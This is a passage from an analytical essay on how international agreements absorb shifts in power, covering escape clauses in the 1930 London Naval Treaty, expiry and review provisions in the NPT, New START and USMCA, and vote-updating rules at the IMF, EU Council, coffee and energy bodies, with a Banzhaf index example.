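States choose whether to have an antidumping mechanism, which makes its effects hard to isolate. A government that already plans to open its markets has a good reason to create a mechanism first, and the plan would then explain both the mechanism and the low tariffs. Causation can also run the other way, since Kucik and Reinhardt find that joining the WTO makes a state more likely to adopt a mechanism. They therefore modelled the adoption decision and the selection of states into the WTO along with the outcomes, and the three results held. The corrected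 results depend on assumptions about why states adopt the mechanism, but they are much better evidence than a simple comparison of tariffs.

The findings suggest that an agreement can allow easy escape and still contain meaningful commitments. However, they concern how states join and how much they promise, not whether an escape device keeps a member in when its power changes.

### The naval escalator of 1930

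Arms agreements seldom contain escape clauses. Rosendorff and Milner note that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had none, although such treaties often let a party withdraw when its "supreme interests" are at stake. They attribute this to arms control exposing leaders to fewer domestic shocks than trade does. Another likely reason is that a government can remove a tariff in a day, whereas a warship built during a suspension is still there when the suspension ends.

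The London Naval Treaty of 1930 is an exception, with an escape clause that responded to foreign navies instead of domestic lobbies. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had limited battleships and aircraft carriers, and Part III of the London treaty set tonnage limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines that the United States, Britain and Japan had to meet by the end of 1936. France and Italy could not settle their differences and stayed out of Part III. Britain feared that their rivalry would threaten it in the Mediterranean, so, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), the three powers added an "escalator" clause as an afterthought.

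Article 21 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, let a party exceed its tonnage limits if it believed that new construction by a state outside Part III materially affected its security. The party had to tell the other two how much extra tonnage it required, in which categories and why, but it did not need their consent. The other two could make a proportionate increase in the same categories, and were to consult about the situation.

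Because its partners could match any increase, a party could use the clause to catch up with an outsider but not to gain on them. This made abuse less attractive without any court or compensation. The clause also made it easier for Britain to accept limits while two nearby navies had none, which fits Rosendorff and Milner's argument that escape clauses help states reach agreement.

Britain first used the escape clause, Article 21, on 15 July 1936, to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000. The New Zealand Herald reported that it did so because more than 70 submarines had been begun or planned in Europe and Britain was short of new destroyers, with only 27 due to replace 117. Britain had first tried friendly negotiation, but the American secretary of state, Hull, replied in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* that invoking Article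 21 would be preferable. He also reserved the right to a matching increase.

The United States then kept 40,000 tons of its own, "very reluctantly", according to the Horowhenua Chronicle's *Old Naval Vessels* (1936). Japan's limit for destroyers was 105,500 tons, so its proportionate share came to about 28,000. It did not have enough old destroyers to make up that amount, so it announced that it would keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines.

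This was a problem because Britain had not named submarines. The United States objected that Japan had no legal right to the submarines unless it invoked Article 21 itself, which Japan agreed to do in December. In its reply, attached to the *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*, the United States accepted that Japan was the "sole judge" of its own security but insisted that Article 21 was the only lawful way past the limits. Both governments took the procedure seriously even though it could not stop Japan from keeping the ships.

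The reasons became looser as parties kept using the clause. Article 21 required new construction by an outside power as the justification. When Britain decided in December to keep five old cruisers as well, the First Lord of the Admiralty cited "the deterioration of the general international situation", as Hansard's *HC Deb 17 December 1936 vol 318 cc2632-4* (1936) records. Japan cited the needs of national defence in the same situation. Nobody could reject these reasons, because each party judged its own case.

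In the last two weeks of the treaty, one escape led to others. The U.S. Department of State's *List of Papers* dates Japan's formal notice about submarines to 28 December. On 29 December the United States announced a matching increase in cruisers, and Japan decided to keep an old cruiser in response to Britain's five. On 30 December, the day before the limits expired, the United States claimed a matching increase in submarines.

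The damage was modest. The three navies used the clause to keep old ships, and the First Lord told Parliament that the decision on the cruisers would certainly not affect the other powers' building programmes. Papers Past's *Britain to Retain Five Cruisers* reports that Britain also promised to keep its five cruisers for no more than five years and to convert them into anti-aircraft ships. But the clause was used only in the last few months before the limits ended, so this is a weak test of whether it could have held an arms agreement together for long.

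The escalator clause did nothing to keep Japan in the system. Japan had withdrawn from the talks on a successor treaty in January 1936, six months before anyone used the clause, after the other powers rejected its demand for a "common upper limit" on all navies. The clause dealt with a build-up by outsiders and offered nothing to a member whose power had outgrown its allotted share. Japan wanted a larger share, but the clause could only raise everyone's tonnage in the proportions fixed in 1930, which kept Japan's destroyers at about 70 percent of the American level however often the parties used it.

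### When the pressure does not pass

Escape clauses suit temporary pressure to defect. Bown and Crowley (2013) test the idea that when a surge in imports gives a government a stronger reason to defect, a period of special protection relieves the pressure and the agreement survives. Pressure is also temporary in Rosendorff and Milner's model, which draws it independently each period from the same distribution, so a crisis in one period does not make one in the next more likely. The model also assumes that the two countries are identical, and both assumptions rule out a shift in power between them.

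In the trade example, suppose that one member's gain from raising its barriers rises permanently to 9. Its outside option has improved, because it would now lose 1 per period from a collapse instead of 6.8. If using the escape clause means giving up 4, it escapes in every period. Its partner loses 10 each time and gets back about 1 on average from its own occasional escapes, for a net loss of 9. The partner would lose only 6.8 from a collapse, since it could then keep its own barriers up permanently. It therefore ends the agreement, although the rising member has followed the escape procedure.

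The partner would stay if it received the price of 4, because its net loss would fall to 5. Compensation of the kind GATT required can thus hold a regime together for longer than a price that benefits nobody. But the rising member would then be permanently exempt in exchange for compensation. Although the regime would keep both members, it would not have absorbed the shift, because its central restraint would no longer bind the rising member.

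The penalty for using an escape clause may change as power shifts. If the penalty is retaliation, it depends on how much the injured states can hurt the member that uses the clause. A rising economy with many other customers may lose little from retaliation, so the member most likely to overuse the clause can face the lightest penalty.

The best defence of escape clauses is that they give members time to renegotiate. Members often cannot tell at first whether a shock will last, and repeated escapes give them evidence that the old terms no longer fit. In the example, after the rising member pays its partner 4 to escape, it still gains 5 per period and the partner still loses 6, ignoring the partner's own escapes. If the partner instead paid the rising member 5.5 to obey, both would be better off by 0.5. An escape clause can keep them together while they work out such a deal. It may also spread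 a large adjustment over several years, and a gradual power shift is easier for a regime to survive than a sudden one.

However, a member that can already get relief easily is in no hurry to negotiate. Giving it more time helps only if escape becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts, as under the WTO's three-year rule, or if repeated use obliges the members to reopen the terms. Rosendorff and Milner expect renegotiating a whole agreement to be far more burdensome than an escape and less likely to succeed, so it may be better to reopen only the obligation that a member keeps suspending.

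In 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a successor naval treaty that limited the size and guns of individual ships but not total tonnage. In the text kept by the National Library of New Zealand, one escape clause covered "any change of circumstances" but let a party depart from its building programme only for the current year. In 1937 British officials still feared that if Japan's conduct drove others to use the treaty's escalator clause, it would "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to a telegram published by the U.S. Department of State.

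The treaty survived the escalation. After several months of correspondence, the three governments signed an agreement, listed in the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol signed June 30, 1938*, that raised the limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Using the escape clause had led to new terms, but only among states that still wanted a treaty, which did not include Japan, whose rise had strained the old limits.

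## Do expiry dates and scheduled reviews help a regime adjust?

Members that need more than a temporary escape have to reopen the regime's terms. They can schedule this with a sunset clause, under which the agreement expires unless they renew it, or a review clause, which requires them to reconsider the terms at a set time even if the agreement is not due to expire. They can also adopt an interim agreement, as Intelsat's founding members did in 1964, which sets provisional terms while they negotiate permanent ones.

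A sunset clause puts more pressure on a member that likes the current terms than a review clause does. If the agreement has only a review clause, that member can refuse to concede anything and keep what it has, whereas with a sunset clause it risks losing the agreement. An interim agreement may have either effect, depending on whether the provisional terms lapse or continue when talks fail.

The typical international agreement has an expiry date, according to a random sample in Barbara Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016). More than 80 percent of the economic agreements in the sample have one, but only just over half of the environmental agreements do.

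### How long should an agreement last?

States often sign an agreement without knowing who will gain most from it. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos models how they deal with this. Two parties agree on how to divide the expected gains, then learn from experience how the agreement actually divides them. They can make the agreement permanent at once, or let it run for a set time, renegotiate it and then make it permanent. Both dislike risk, so each fears a loss more than it values the chance of an equal gain. Renegotiation restores the division they intended, which insures both against a bad deal.

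This insurance is worth more when the parties are more uncertain about how the agreement will divide the gains. It is worth less when renegotiating is expensive, or when outcomes vary a lot for reasons other than the agreement ("noise"). For example, a state's fishing catch may fall because of the quotas or because of the weather.

A simplified example shows how these factors set the best duration. Two states plan to share a fishery for 20 years. The risk of a lopsided division lowers the agreement's value by 2 a year. They can renegotiate once, which lowers the value by 10 but ends the yearly loss if they know by then which way the division is skewed. The chance that they still don't know halves with every year of experience.

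If the parties renegotiate after one year, they have an even chance of knowing what to correct, and their expected net gain is 9. After four years the chance is 94 percent and the net gain peaks at 20. After ten years they are almost certain to know, but half the period has passed and the net gain is down to 10. If there is more noise, and the chance of not knowing falls by only a fifth each year, the best time to renegotiate is after six years, with a net gain of 10.7. If renegotiating cost 25 instead of 10, it would still be worthwhile in the first case, but in the noisier case a permanent agreement from the start would be better.

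*Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011), a reader's summary, points out that renegotiation in the model reflects what the parties have learned, not changes in their bargaining power. Once they know how the agreement works, they have no need to reopen it. But power can keep shifting, so a regime that has to absorb those shifts needs repeated chances to renegotiate.

Koremenos studies this problem in the coffee trade in *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (2002). The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 raised and stabilized prices by giving each exporting country a quota, which also determined its votes. As she explains in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers whose output was growing fast wanted flexible shares. A limited term settled the dispute because each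 side could accept the quotas for a few years. Members changed the distribution in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent under the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent in 1983.

The coffee regime therefore absorbed a power shift. The leading exporter gave up part of its quota, and exports stayed restricted. But conditions were favourable, because the shift was gradual, every exporter gained from higher prices, and importing countries helped enforce the quotas. The United States, the most important importer, took part largely because it feared that economic collapse in Latin America would help its Cold War rivals. Koremenos doubts that it would have joined an agreement without an end date.

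In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos tested when states choose finite terms, using a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. She predicted that states would use finite terms more often when they faced more uncertainty and were more averse to risk, and less often when such terms were burdensome. The data strongly supported these predictions. Coders counted uncertainty as high if shocks could greatly change the distribution of gains, or if nobody could be sure how the agreement would work in practice. Koremenos later described the project's data set as containing 234 agreements, 60 percent of which meet this standard. One group of coders judged the problems states faced and another recorded the terms they chose, so knowing the terms could not influence judgements about the problems.

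These results show that states choose expiry dates for good reasons, but not that the dates keep cooperation going. Testing the second claim would require comparing how long cooperation lasted under finite and indefinite agreements that faced similar uncertainty. Koremenos is right that an expired treaty is not always a failure, since many are followed by another. The United States and Taiwan, for instance, made four successive agreements on farm exports between 1957 and 1967, with different goods and quantities each time.

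A finite term also makes an agreement easier to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) finds that agreements without one took twice as long to negotiate.

Members can also abandon a regime as they learn whom it favours. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models a regime that favours one of two members, neither of which knows at first which one it is. They learn gradually through disputes, and either can leave at any time. A member leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that the regime favours the other, which may be too early or too late. In Koremenos's model, the same discovery leads to a better division because the parties can renegotiate. Scheduled reviews are useful if they give a disappointed member a realistic chance of new terms before it decides to leave.

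### What happens if the members cannot agree?

The reversion point is what applies if a review or renewal ends without agreement. It determines which members gain leverage, because a member will reject any proposal that leaves it worse off than the reversion point.

In the earlier example, the regime yields benefits of 1 per period, and its collapse costs each member 0.1. The treaty gives the founder 0.7 and the rising member 0.3, but the founder's relative power has slipped to 0.62. The rising member would get only 0.28 by leaving, so it can't credibly threaten to leave. The members now hold a review and split evenly whatever they gain by agreeing.

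| Reversion point | Founder gets without a deal | Rising member gets without a deal | Founder's share after a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The existing terms continue | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The agreement ends | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| The restraints continue, but some benefits stop | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

If the existing terms continue, the founder has no reason to give anything up and the review changes nothing. If the agreement ends, the founder's share falls to 0.62, which equals its relative power. An expiry date can therefore adjust shares to match power, as an updating rule would, without a formula. However, each expiry puts the whole regime at risk, and 0.2 per period is lost if the talks fail. In the third row, the members keep the regime's restraints and lose only 0.1 between them until they agree.

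Expiry favours the member that would lose least without the agreement, which is not always the rising member. If the founder would lose 0.05 from a collapse and the rising member 0.15, the founder would get 0.67 instead of 0.62. A founder whose power was growing could also use an expiry date to demand more than its original share.

An expiry date can even lead a declining founder to break the regime early. In the earlier example, the founder's power was about to fall from 0.7 to 0.5, and it would stay only if it could count on at least 0.556 afterwards. A treaty that expires just after the fall cannot guarantee this, because the new bargain would give the founder 0.5. Even if the founder took the entire benefit in the first period, staying would be worth 5.5, compared with 6 for breaking the regime at once. The rising member gains from an expiry date partly because the founder's guarantees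 expire too. A founder that can lock in an advantage by leaving will want those guarantees to outlast the date.

A review's timing relative to elections can matter, as well as its timing relative to a power shift. *Re-election and Renegotiation* models talks in which one government may lose an election before the next round and any existing agreement is the basis for later bargaining. The prospect of a new government can help the negotiations or make them fail. A government that expects a more demanding successor on the other side may want to settle early.

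### Four agreements that reached their dates

The treaty texts of four well-known agreements give very different answers to what follows a failure to agree:

| Agreement | Term | Who decides | Reversion point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until two years after a notice to terminate | Any one party could end it for all five | No limits |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | 25 years from 1970 | A majority chose how long to extend it | Not stated, but every listed option was an extension |
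| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 | Both parties together | No limits |
| United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), 2020 | 16 years, with a review after 6 | All three must confirm an extension | Existing terms until 2036, with annual reviews |

Before it lapsed, the Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Article XXI called for a conference after eight years to consider new technology, and for another whenever a party believed that changed circumstances materially affected its security. But amendments needed mutual agreement, so if a conference failed, the old ratios continued and the United States and the British Empire kept their advantage.

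Article XXIII of the Washington Naval Treaty gave Japan more leverage, since Japan's notice alone could end the treaty for everyone. Japan gave notice in December 1934, but the other powers still rejected its demand for naval equality, and the limits ended two years later.

The threat of expiry did not sway the United States because it could afford an unlimited naval arms race much better than Japan could. In 1940 Congress authorized an expansion of the American fleet by about 70 percent. Expiry favoured Japan less than its leaders seem to have believed. The clause also removed limits among states that still wanted them, so Britain, the United States and France needed their 1936 treaty. By contrast, Article 34.6 of the USMCA keeps the agreement in force for the remaining parties if one withdraws (International Trade Administration, *Final Provisions*, 2023).

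**The NPT became permanent without redistributing control.** The treaty recognizes as nuclear powers only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Other members must forgo nuclear weapons, and all members undertake to negotiate towards disarmament. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, the United States' European allies demanded the initial 25-year term because they worried about the treaty's effects on their security and economies. Koremenos uses the case to support her learning model. Some members had feared, for example, that the treaty would obstruct European integration, and they learned from experience that it did not.

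In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons had some leverage, because Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required a conference to decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. These states could have held out for short periods and pressed for disarmament at each renewal. Instead, the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. It also adopted a stronger review process, a set of disarmament goals and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, but the extension did not depend on anyone meeting these goals.

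The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty thus gave up their strongest leverage, the threat to let it expire, in exchange for promises they could no longer enforce that way. They still hold reviews every five years, but the existing terms now continue whatever happens, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document. The long trial period helped make the treaty acceptable and durable, but it did not help the regime adjust to shifts in power, since the same five states still hold the privileged status that the 1967 cutoff gave them.

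**New START lapsed, and by late 2026 nothing had replaced it.** The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. They used the full five-year extension in 2021, so the treaty provided for no further extension when it expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

New START's expiry left the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments discussed a successor. In August, when that period would have ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Moscow had offered to keep the main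 limits temporarily, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that the Kremlin's spokesman said in late September that arms control talks should have begun "yesterday". The three countries' leaders then met in Shenzhen in November. According to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. This agreement is a statement of intent and does not limit any country's arsenal.

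The most important power shift in this case was the rise of China, which was outside the treaty. Its growing arsenal made a two-party limit less attractive to the United States, but China had no obligation to attend a review or accept a share of any limit. An expiry date can force members to reconsider their terms, but it cannot compel an outsider to take part. Here, expiry left the two largest nuclear powers without the limits they had already agreed on.

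**The USMCA review gave the United States, the strongest member, leverage.** The first Trump administration asked for a five-year sunset clause when it negotiated the agreement. Canada and Mexico objected that this would create uncertainty for investors. The three countries compromised on a 16-year term with a joint review after six years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026). Robert Lighthizer, then the US trade representative, defended the review by saying it gave Congress more oversight than an "eternal" trade agreement would.

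On 1 July 2026 Canada and Mexico supported renewing the agreement, but the United States declined to renew it "in its current form". Under Article 34.7, the existing terms stay in force until 1 July 2036. The three countries must review the agreement every year, and they can restore a full 16-year term at any time if all three heads of government confirm it in writing.

This reversion point formally gives Canada and Mexico a decade of protection, but Wolters Kluwer's *The 2026 USMCA Review* argues that the leverage created by the 2036 date leaves substantial room for what amounts to a renegotiation. The United States has more of this leverage because the two smaller economies depend more on the American market than it does on theirs. It could also add to its leverage from outside the agreement. In August it put 50 percent tariffs on certain Canadian products under a separate US law, and Canada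 responded with countermeasures. Mendoza (2026), in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*, puts the affected trade at about 20 billion US dollars.

Talks with Mexico moved faster. The two governments finished a third round in July and planned a fourth for September. Mexico's economy minister said that more than 80 percent of exports met the agreement's rules of origin and would stay exempt from new US tariffs (Xinhua, *Mexico reports progress in trilateral trade pact review*, 2026).

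The United States and Canada had not announced any official review talks by late September. Their leaders met for just under 20 minutes on 18 November, and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, described negotiations as "two steps forward, one step back", as Percival reports in *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (2026). In early December the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the coming G20 summit could be an opportunity for an interim agreement among all three countries. EconoTimes' *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (2026) adds that technical talks might continue even after a deal on the main points.

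The review may yet produce new terms, but they would be weak evidence that it had absorbed a power shift, because the United States was already the strongest member when it signed. Carney's explanation is that the United States "fundamentally changed its trade objectives". A review clause gives a member the same chance to seek new terms whether its power has changed or only its government's aims.

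### Does a known end date weaken cooperation?

One objection to expiry dates is that members will cheat as the end approaches. Suppose a member can gain 3 by cheating once, but doing so ends cooperation that would have been worth 1 to it in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.9, four more years of cooperation are worth about 3.1, but three more are worth only 2.4, so the member will cheat when three years remain. The other members can foresee this and have no reason to wait until then, so in theory cooperation fails from the start.

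States can prevent this unravelling if they think renewal is likely enough, because cheating then also puts the next agreement at risk. The danger is greatest when a member already expects no renewal. Japan's navy began designing the battleship *Yamato* while the Washington limits were still in force, and Japan laid it down in November 1937, less than a year after they ended. The ship came to more than 60,000 tons, while the limit had been 35,000.

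The expiry date did not create Japan's wish for a larger navy, and the two-year notice gave the other powers time to prepare too. But notice gives less protection where members can prepare in secret, as they might under a time-limited AI agreement. In trade, preparation is more open and may begin earlier, because a company choosing where to build a factory has to consider tariffs a decade ahead.

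Automatic renewal is one reply to the objection, since it keeps an agreement in force when members cannot agree on a replacement. It might have helped New START, because the American wish to include China would not by itself have ended the limits on Russia. It does much less when a member wants the agreement to end. The Washington treaty would have continued automatically, but Japan could end it by sending a notice.

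A protective reversion point can also keep expiry years away. If the USMCA's members renewed it at every six-year review, it would always have at least ten years left. Now that one member has refused, the remaining term shrinks by a year at each annual review. The protection weakens as 2036 approaches, so Canada and Mexico have less to fear from waiting in 2026 than they will in 2033.

Members could avoid this countdown by keeping the restraints indefinitely and setting an end date only for the shares, votes or privileges that a power shift is likely to make outdated. The founder would then have a reason to bargain, and a failed review would not start an arms race or close a market. Russia's offer to keep New START's limits after the treaty expired would have created a temporary fallback of this kind, but by then it needed American consent. Members are more likely to agree on such a rule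 at the start, before they know which of them it will help.

The protection also depends on how easily a member can withdraw. The USMCA's terms run to 2036, but any party can leave on six months' notice. If the United States decided it would rather have no agreement than the current one, Canada and Mexico could count on the existing terms for only six months.

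## How can voting power follow changes in capability or contribution?

An expiry date makes members bargain again over who gets what, and the talks can fail. An updating rule reduces that risk by settling in advance how votes, seats or dues will change. Such rules matter most under weighted voting, in which members hold different numbers of votes and the founder usually starts with the most. Without an updating rule, privileges stay with the members that first received them, as with the permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

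Rules for updating voting power differ mainly in how much choice they leave to the members that stand to lose it. At the IMF, members negotiate every change, and the largest can block it. In the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws, new population figures change each country's voting weight every January.

### Negotiated weights at the IMF

Each IMF member's quota determines how much money it pays in and most of its votes, since the equal "basic votes" that every member receives make up only about 5 percent of the total. Article III of the IMF's Articles of Agreement, as reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act* (1985), requires a review of all quotas at least every five years. Any change needs 85 percent of the total voting power, and no member's quota can change without its consent.

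The consent rule protects the size of a member's quota, but only the 85 percent voting threshold protects its share of total quotas. The United States holds 17.42 percent of quotas and 16.49 percent of votes, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026). If every other quota rose by 20 percent and the American one stayed the same, the US share of quotas would fall to just under 15 percent. The United States can veto such a change because the other members together hold only 83.51 percent of the votes, which gives it a blocking minority (a share of votes large enough to stop a decision) on its own.

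The original Articles required only a four-fifths majority, which today's American share of the votes would be too small to block. As that share declined, members raised the threshold to 85 percent, which preserved the American veto. Lowering the threshold would require amending the Articles, which takes three-fifths of the members holding 85 percent of the votes, according to the IMF's list of special majorities.

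A formula that members agreed on in 2008 guides the reviews. The IMF explained when it introduced the formula that a member's share of world GDP counts for 50 percent, its openness to trade and payments for 30 percent, the variability of its receipts and capital flows for 15 percent, and its reserves for 5 percent. If a member's share of world GDP doubled from 10 to 20 percent and its shares of the other three measures stayed at 10 percent, its formula share would rise from 10 to 15 percent, before a small adjustment that narrows the gaps between members.

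But the governors need not follow the formula, and Boston University (2025) judged that applying it "appears politically unfeasible". China's economy is several times larger than Japan's, yet China has 6.40 percent of quotas and Japan has 6.47 percent.

The last IMF quota review to change vote shares ended in 2010. It doubled quotas but did not greatly change their relative sizes, and it took full effect only in 2016 (Nordquist and Christoph, *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, 2024). *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* (Ranck and Smith) attributes much of the delay to the US government, whose executive and legislature took five years to agree on the package.

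The next increase, which governors approved in 2023, raises every quota by 50 percent and therefore does not shift voting power among members. Context.ph reports that many members would have supported realigning quotas at the same time. Even this increase cannot take effect until members with 85 percent of quotas consent, so it needs American consent. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), and the United States was not among them. The Executive Board later moved the consent deadline to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

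The United States does not seem to be delaying to protect its influence, since the increase would not reduce it. The administration asked Congress to approve the increase. Ranck and Smith point to a disagreement among US budget agencies over how to count the cost. The Reuters journalists Lawder and Shalal reported that the IMF's head was optimistic in April 2026 that Congress would act that year, and in June an amendment before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have authorised consent. Requiring one member's approval therefore makes a change depend on that member's domestic politics as well.

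Members are now working on a new formula. The guiding principles that the IMF (2026) published in April say that quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, but that a single review should avoid "excessive change" to any member's share. In September the finance chiefs of the BRICS group, which includes China, India and Brazil, again asked for a stronger voice for emerging economies, according to Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026). The five-year reviews guarantee these countries a regular chance to ask for this, but a review does not have to change any shares.

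### Automatic weights in the EU Council

Under Article 16(4) of the consolidated Treaty on European Union, most decisions need votes in favour from at least 55 percent of member states, and those states must represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The second requirement ties each government's voting weight to its country's population.

The EU updates the population figures used in Council votes almost mechanically. The European Commission sends the Council new figures every autumn, according to the Council of the European Union's *Annual update of data at national level on the total population* (2025). The Council's rules require it to adopt figures that match the data available to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, on 30 September. Germany's share of the population counted for votes was 18.49 percent in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Updating of EU Member States’ population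 figures for calculating qualified majority voting* (2024). The Council's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) lowered this share to 18.47 percent for 2026, and Germany had no right to negotiate the change.

The same procedure worked when a large member left. More than a year before the United Kingdom's exit, *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2018/2076* (Council of the European Union, 2018) included a second set of figures that would apply from the day after the exit, so the remaining members did not have to bargain over the United Kingdom's votes.

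The rule also limits the voting power that states gain from population. Germany, France and Italy together have 46.84 percent of the EU's population, more than the 35 percent otherwise needed to block a decision. But they cannot block one alone, because a blocking minority must include at least four states, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*.

Governments did bargain hard over the formula itself. Until 2014 they used negotiated weights that favoured some medium-sized states. Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia together had 63 percent of the votes needed to block a decision (58 of 92). Under the population rule they had 36 percent of the people needed (64 million of 179 million), according to Transport & Environment's *New Council voting means Germany not just Europe's reluctant paymaster*. After heavy Polish lobbying, members added a rule that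 lets a smaller minority, with about 19 percent of the population, suspend a decision while negotiators look for a compromise. Until March 2017 any state could also ask for a vote under the old weights, according to the historical archive CVCE.

The change of formula thus moved far more power than the yearly updates do. Changing it again would be just as hard, because every member state has to ratify a treaty amendment. The Council is also an easy case for automatic updating. Population changes slowly and is a weak guide to what a state could obtain outside the EU. A member whose economy doubled would gain no votes as a result.

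### Votes that follow trade or consumption

The International Coffee Agreement comes closer to measuring what members bring to the regime. Under Article 12 of the 2007 version, exporting countries share 1,000 votes and importing countries another 1,000. Each member has five basic votes, and the remaining votes in each group are divided in proportion to members' average exports or imports over the previous four years. The members' council recalculates the distribution every year.

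The International Coffee Organization's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2022) divides members into exporters and importers, and votes move only within each group. It defines a "distributed majority" as 70 percent of each group's votes, counted separately. If Vietnam's exports grow, it gains votes at the expense of Brazil or Colombia, but the exporters as a whole can never outvote the importers. This makes a member's growth less threatening to the other group. However, an exporter with more than 30 percent of its group's votes could alone block a decision that needs this majority.

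Members have also been able to change the formula because coffee agreements expire. The 2022 text, the eighth since 1962, introduced a new system for calculating votes and contributions, according to Global Coffee Report's *ICO drafts new International Coffee Agreement*. The EU's formula, by contrast, has no end date.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries founded in 1974 to share supplies in a crisis, ties votes to oil consumption. Article 62 of its founding agreement gave each member three general votes and divided another 100 according to consumption. The United States started with 51 of the 148 votes. An ordinary decision needed 60 percent of the combined total, so the United States could not block one alone but could with Japan, which had 18.

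Article 62 requires the IEA to review its voting weights every year, but any change needs a unanimous decision. Adjustment is therefore not automatic, because a member whose share of consumption has fallen has to vote to reduce its own weight. This makes the IEA's frequent reviews easier to block than the IMF's infrequent ones.

The IEA's voting weights also cannot account for oil consumption in countries outside the agency. China and India are now among the world's largest oil consumers, but only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, can join. An updating rule redistributes votes among existing members, so no formula, however accurate, can adjust for the rise of a country outside the regime.

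Intelsat used a similar measure, basing votes on how much each member used its satellites.

### Seats for the most capable members

A regime can also reward capability with a place on its governing body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites, has a 35-seat Board of Governors. Under Article VI of its Statute, the outgoing board designates the ten agency members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of source materials such as uranium. It also designates the most advanced member from each region not represented among the ten. These designations usually fill 13 seats, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22. Every governor has one vote.

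The Statute contains no formula for "most advanced", so the board decides which states qualify, and the current leaders already sit on it. That makes the rule flexible, but incumbents are unlikely to vote themselves off. When China joined the agency in 1984, members amended the Statute to designate ten leading states instead of nine, and no state had to give up its seat. Enlarging the board is an easy way to admit a rising member, but each new seat dilutes the others and makes the board slower. Enlargement can also take years. The change from nine to ten did not enter into force until 1989.

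All members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) elect its council. Article 50 of the founding convention requires them to give adequate representation to states "of chief importance in air transport", among others. Russia had long held a seat in this category, but it failed to win re-election in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine, even though its airspace was still the largest in the world. Elections let members reject a state whose conduct they object to, so seats don't follow capability alone.

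The founding convention of the shipping agency now called the International Maritime Organization reserved at least eight places on its safety committee for "the largest ship-owning nations". Registered tonnage was easy to observe but was a poor guide to who controlled the ships. Liberia ranked third and Panama eighth by tonnage in 1959, mainly because foreign owners had registered ships there. The assembly left both countries off the committee. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960 that the assembly had no discretion to do this, because "largest" referred to registered tonnage.

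### Why a small loss of votes can be a large loss of power

A member's share of the votes can differ greatly from its influence over decisions. The Banzhaf index measures influence by how often a member's vote is decisive. To calculate it, one lists every combination of members with enough votes to win and identifies the members whose departure would make that combination lose. A member's power is the number of times it is decisive, divided by the total for all members.

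Suppose a founder has 50 votes, two other members have 30 and 20, and a decision needs 51. Later, the founder's share falls to 40 votes, and the others have 35 and 25.

| Members voting in favour | Decisive members with votes of 50, 30 and 20 | Decisive members with votes of 40, 35 and 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Founder and second member | Both | Both |
| Founder and third member | Both | Both |
| Second and third members | None, because they lose with 50 votes | Both |
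| All three | Founder | None |
| **Power of each member** | **60%, 20%, 20%** | **33.3% each** |

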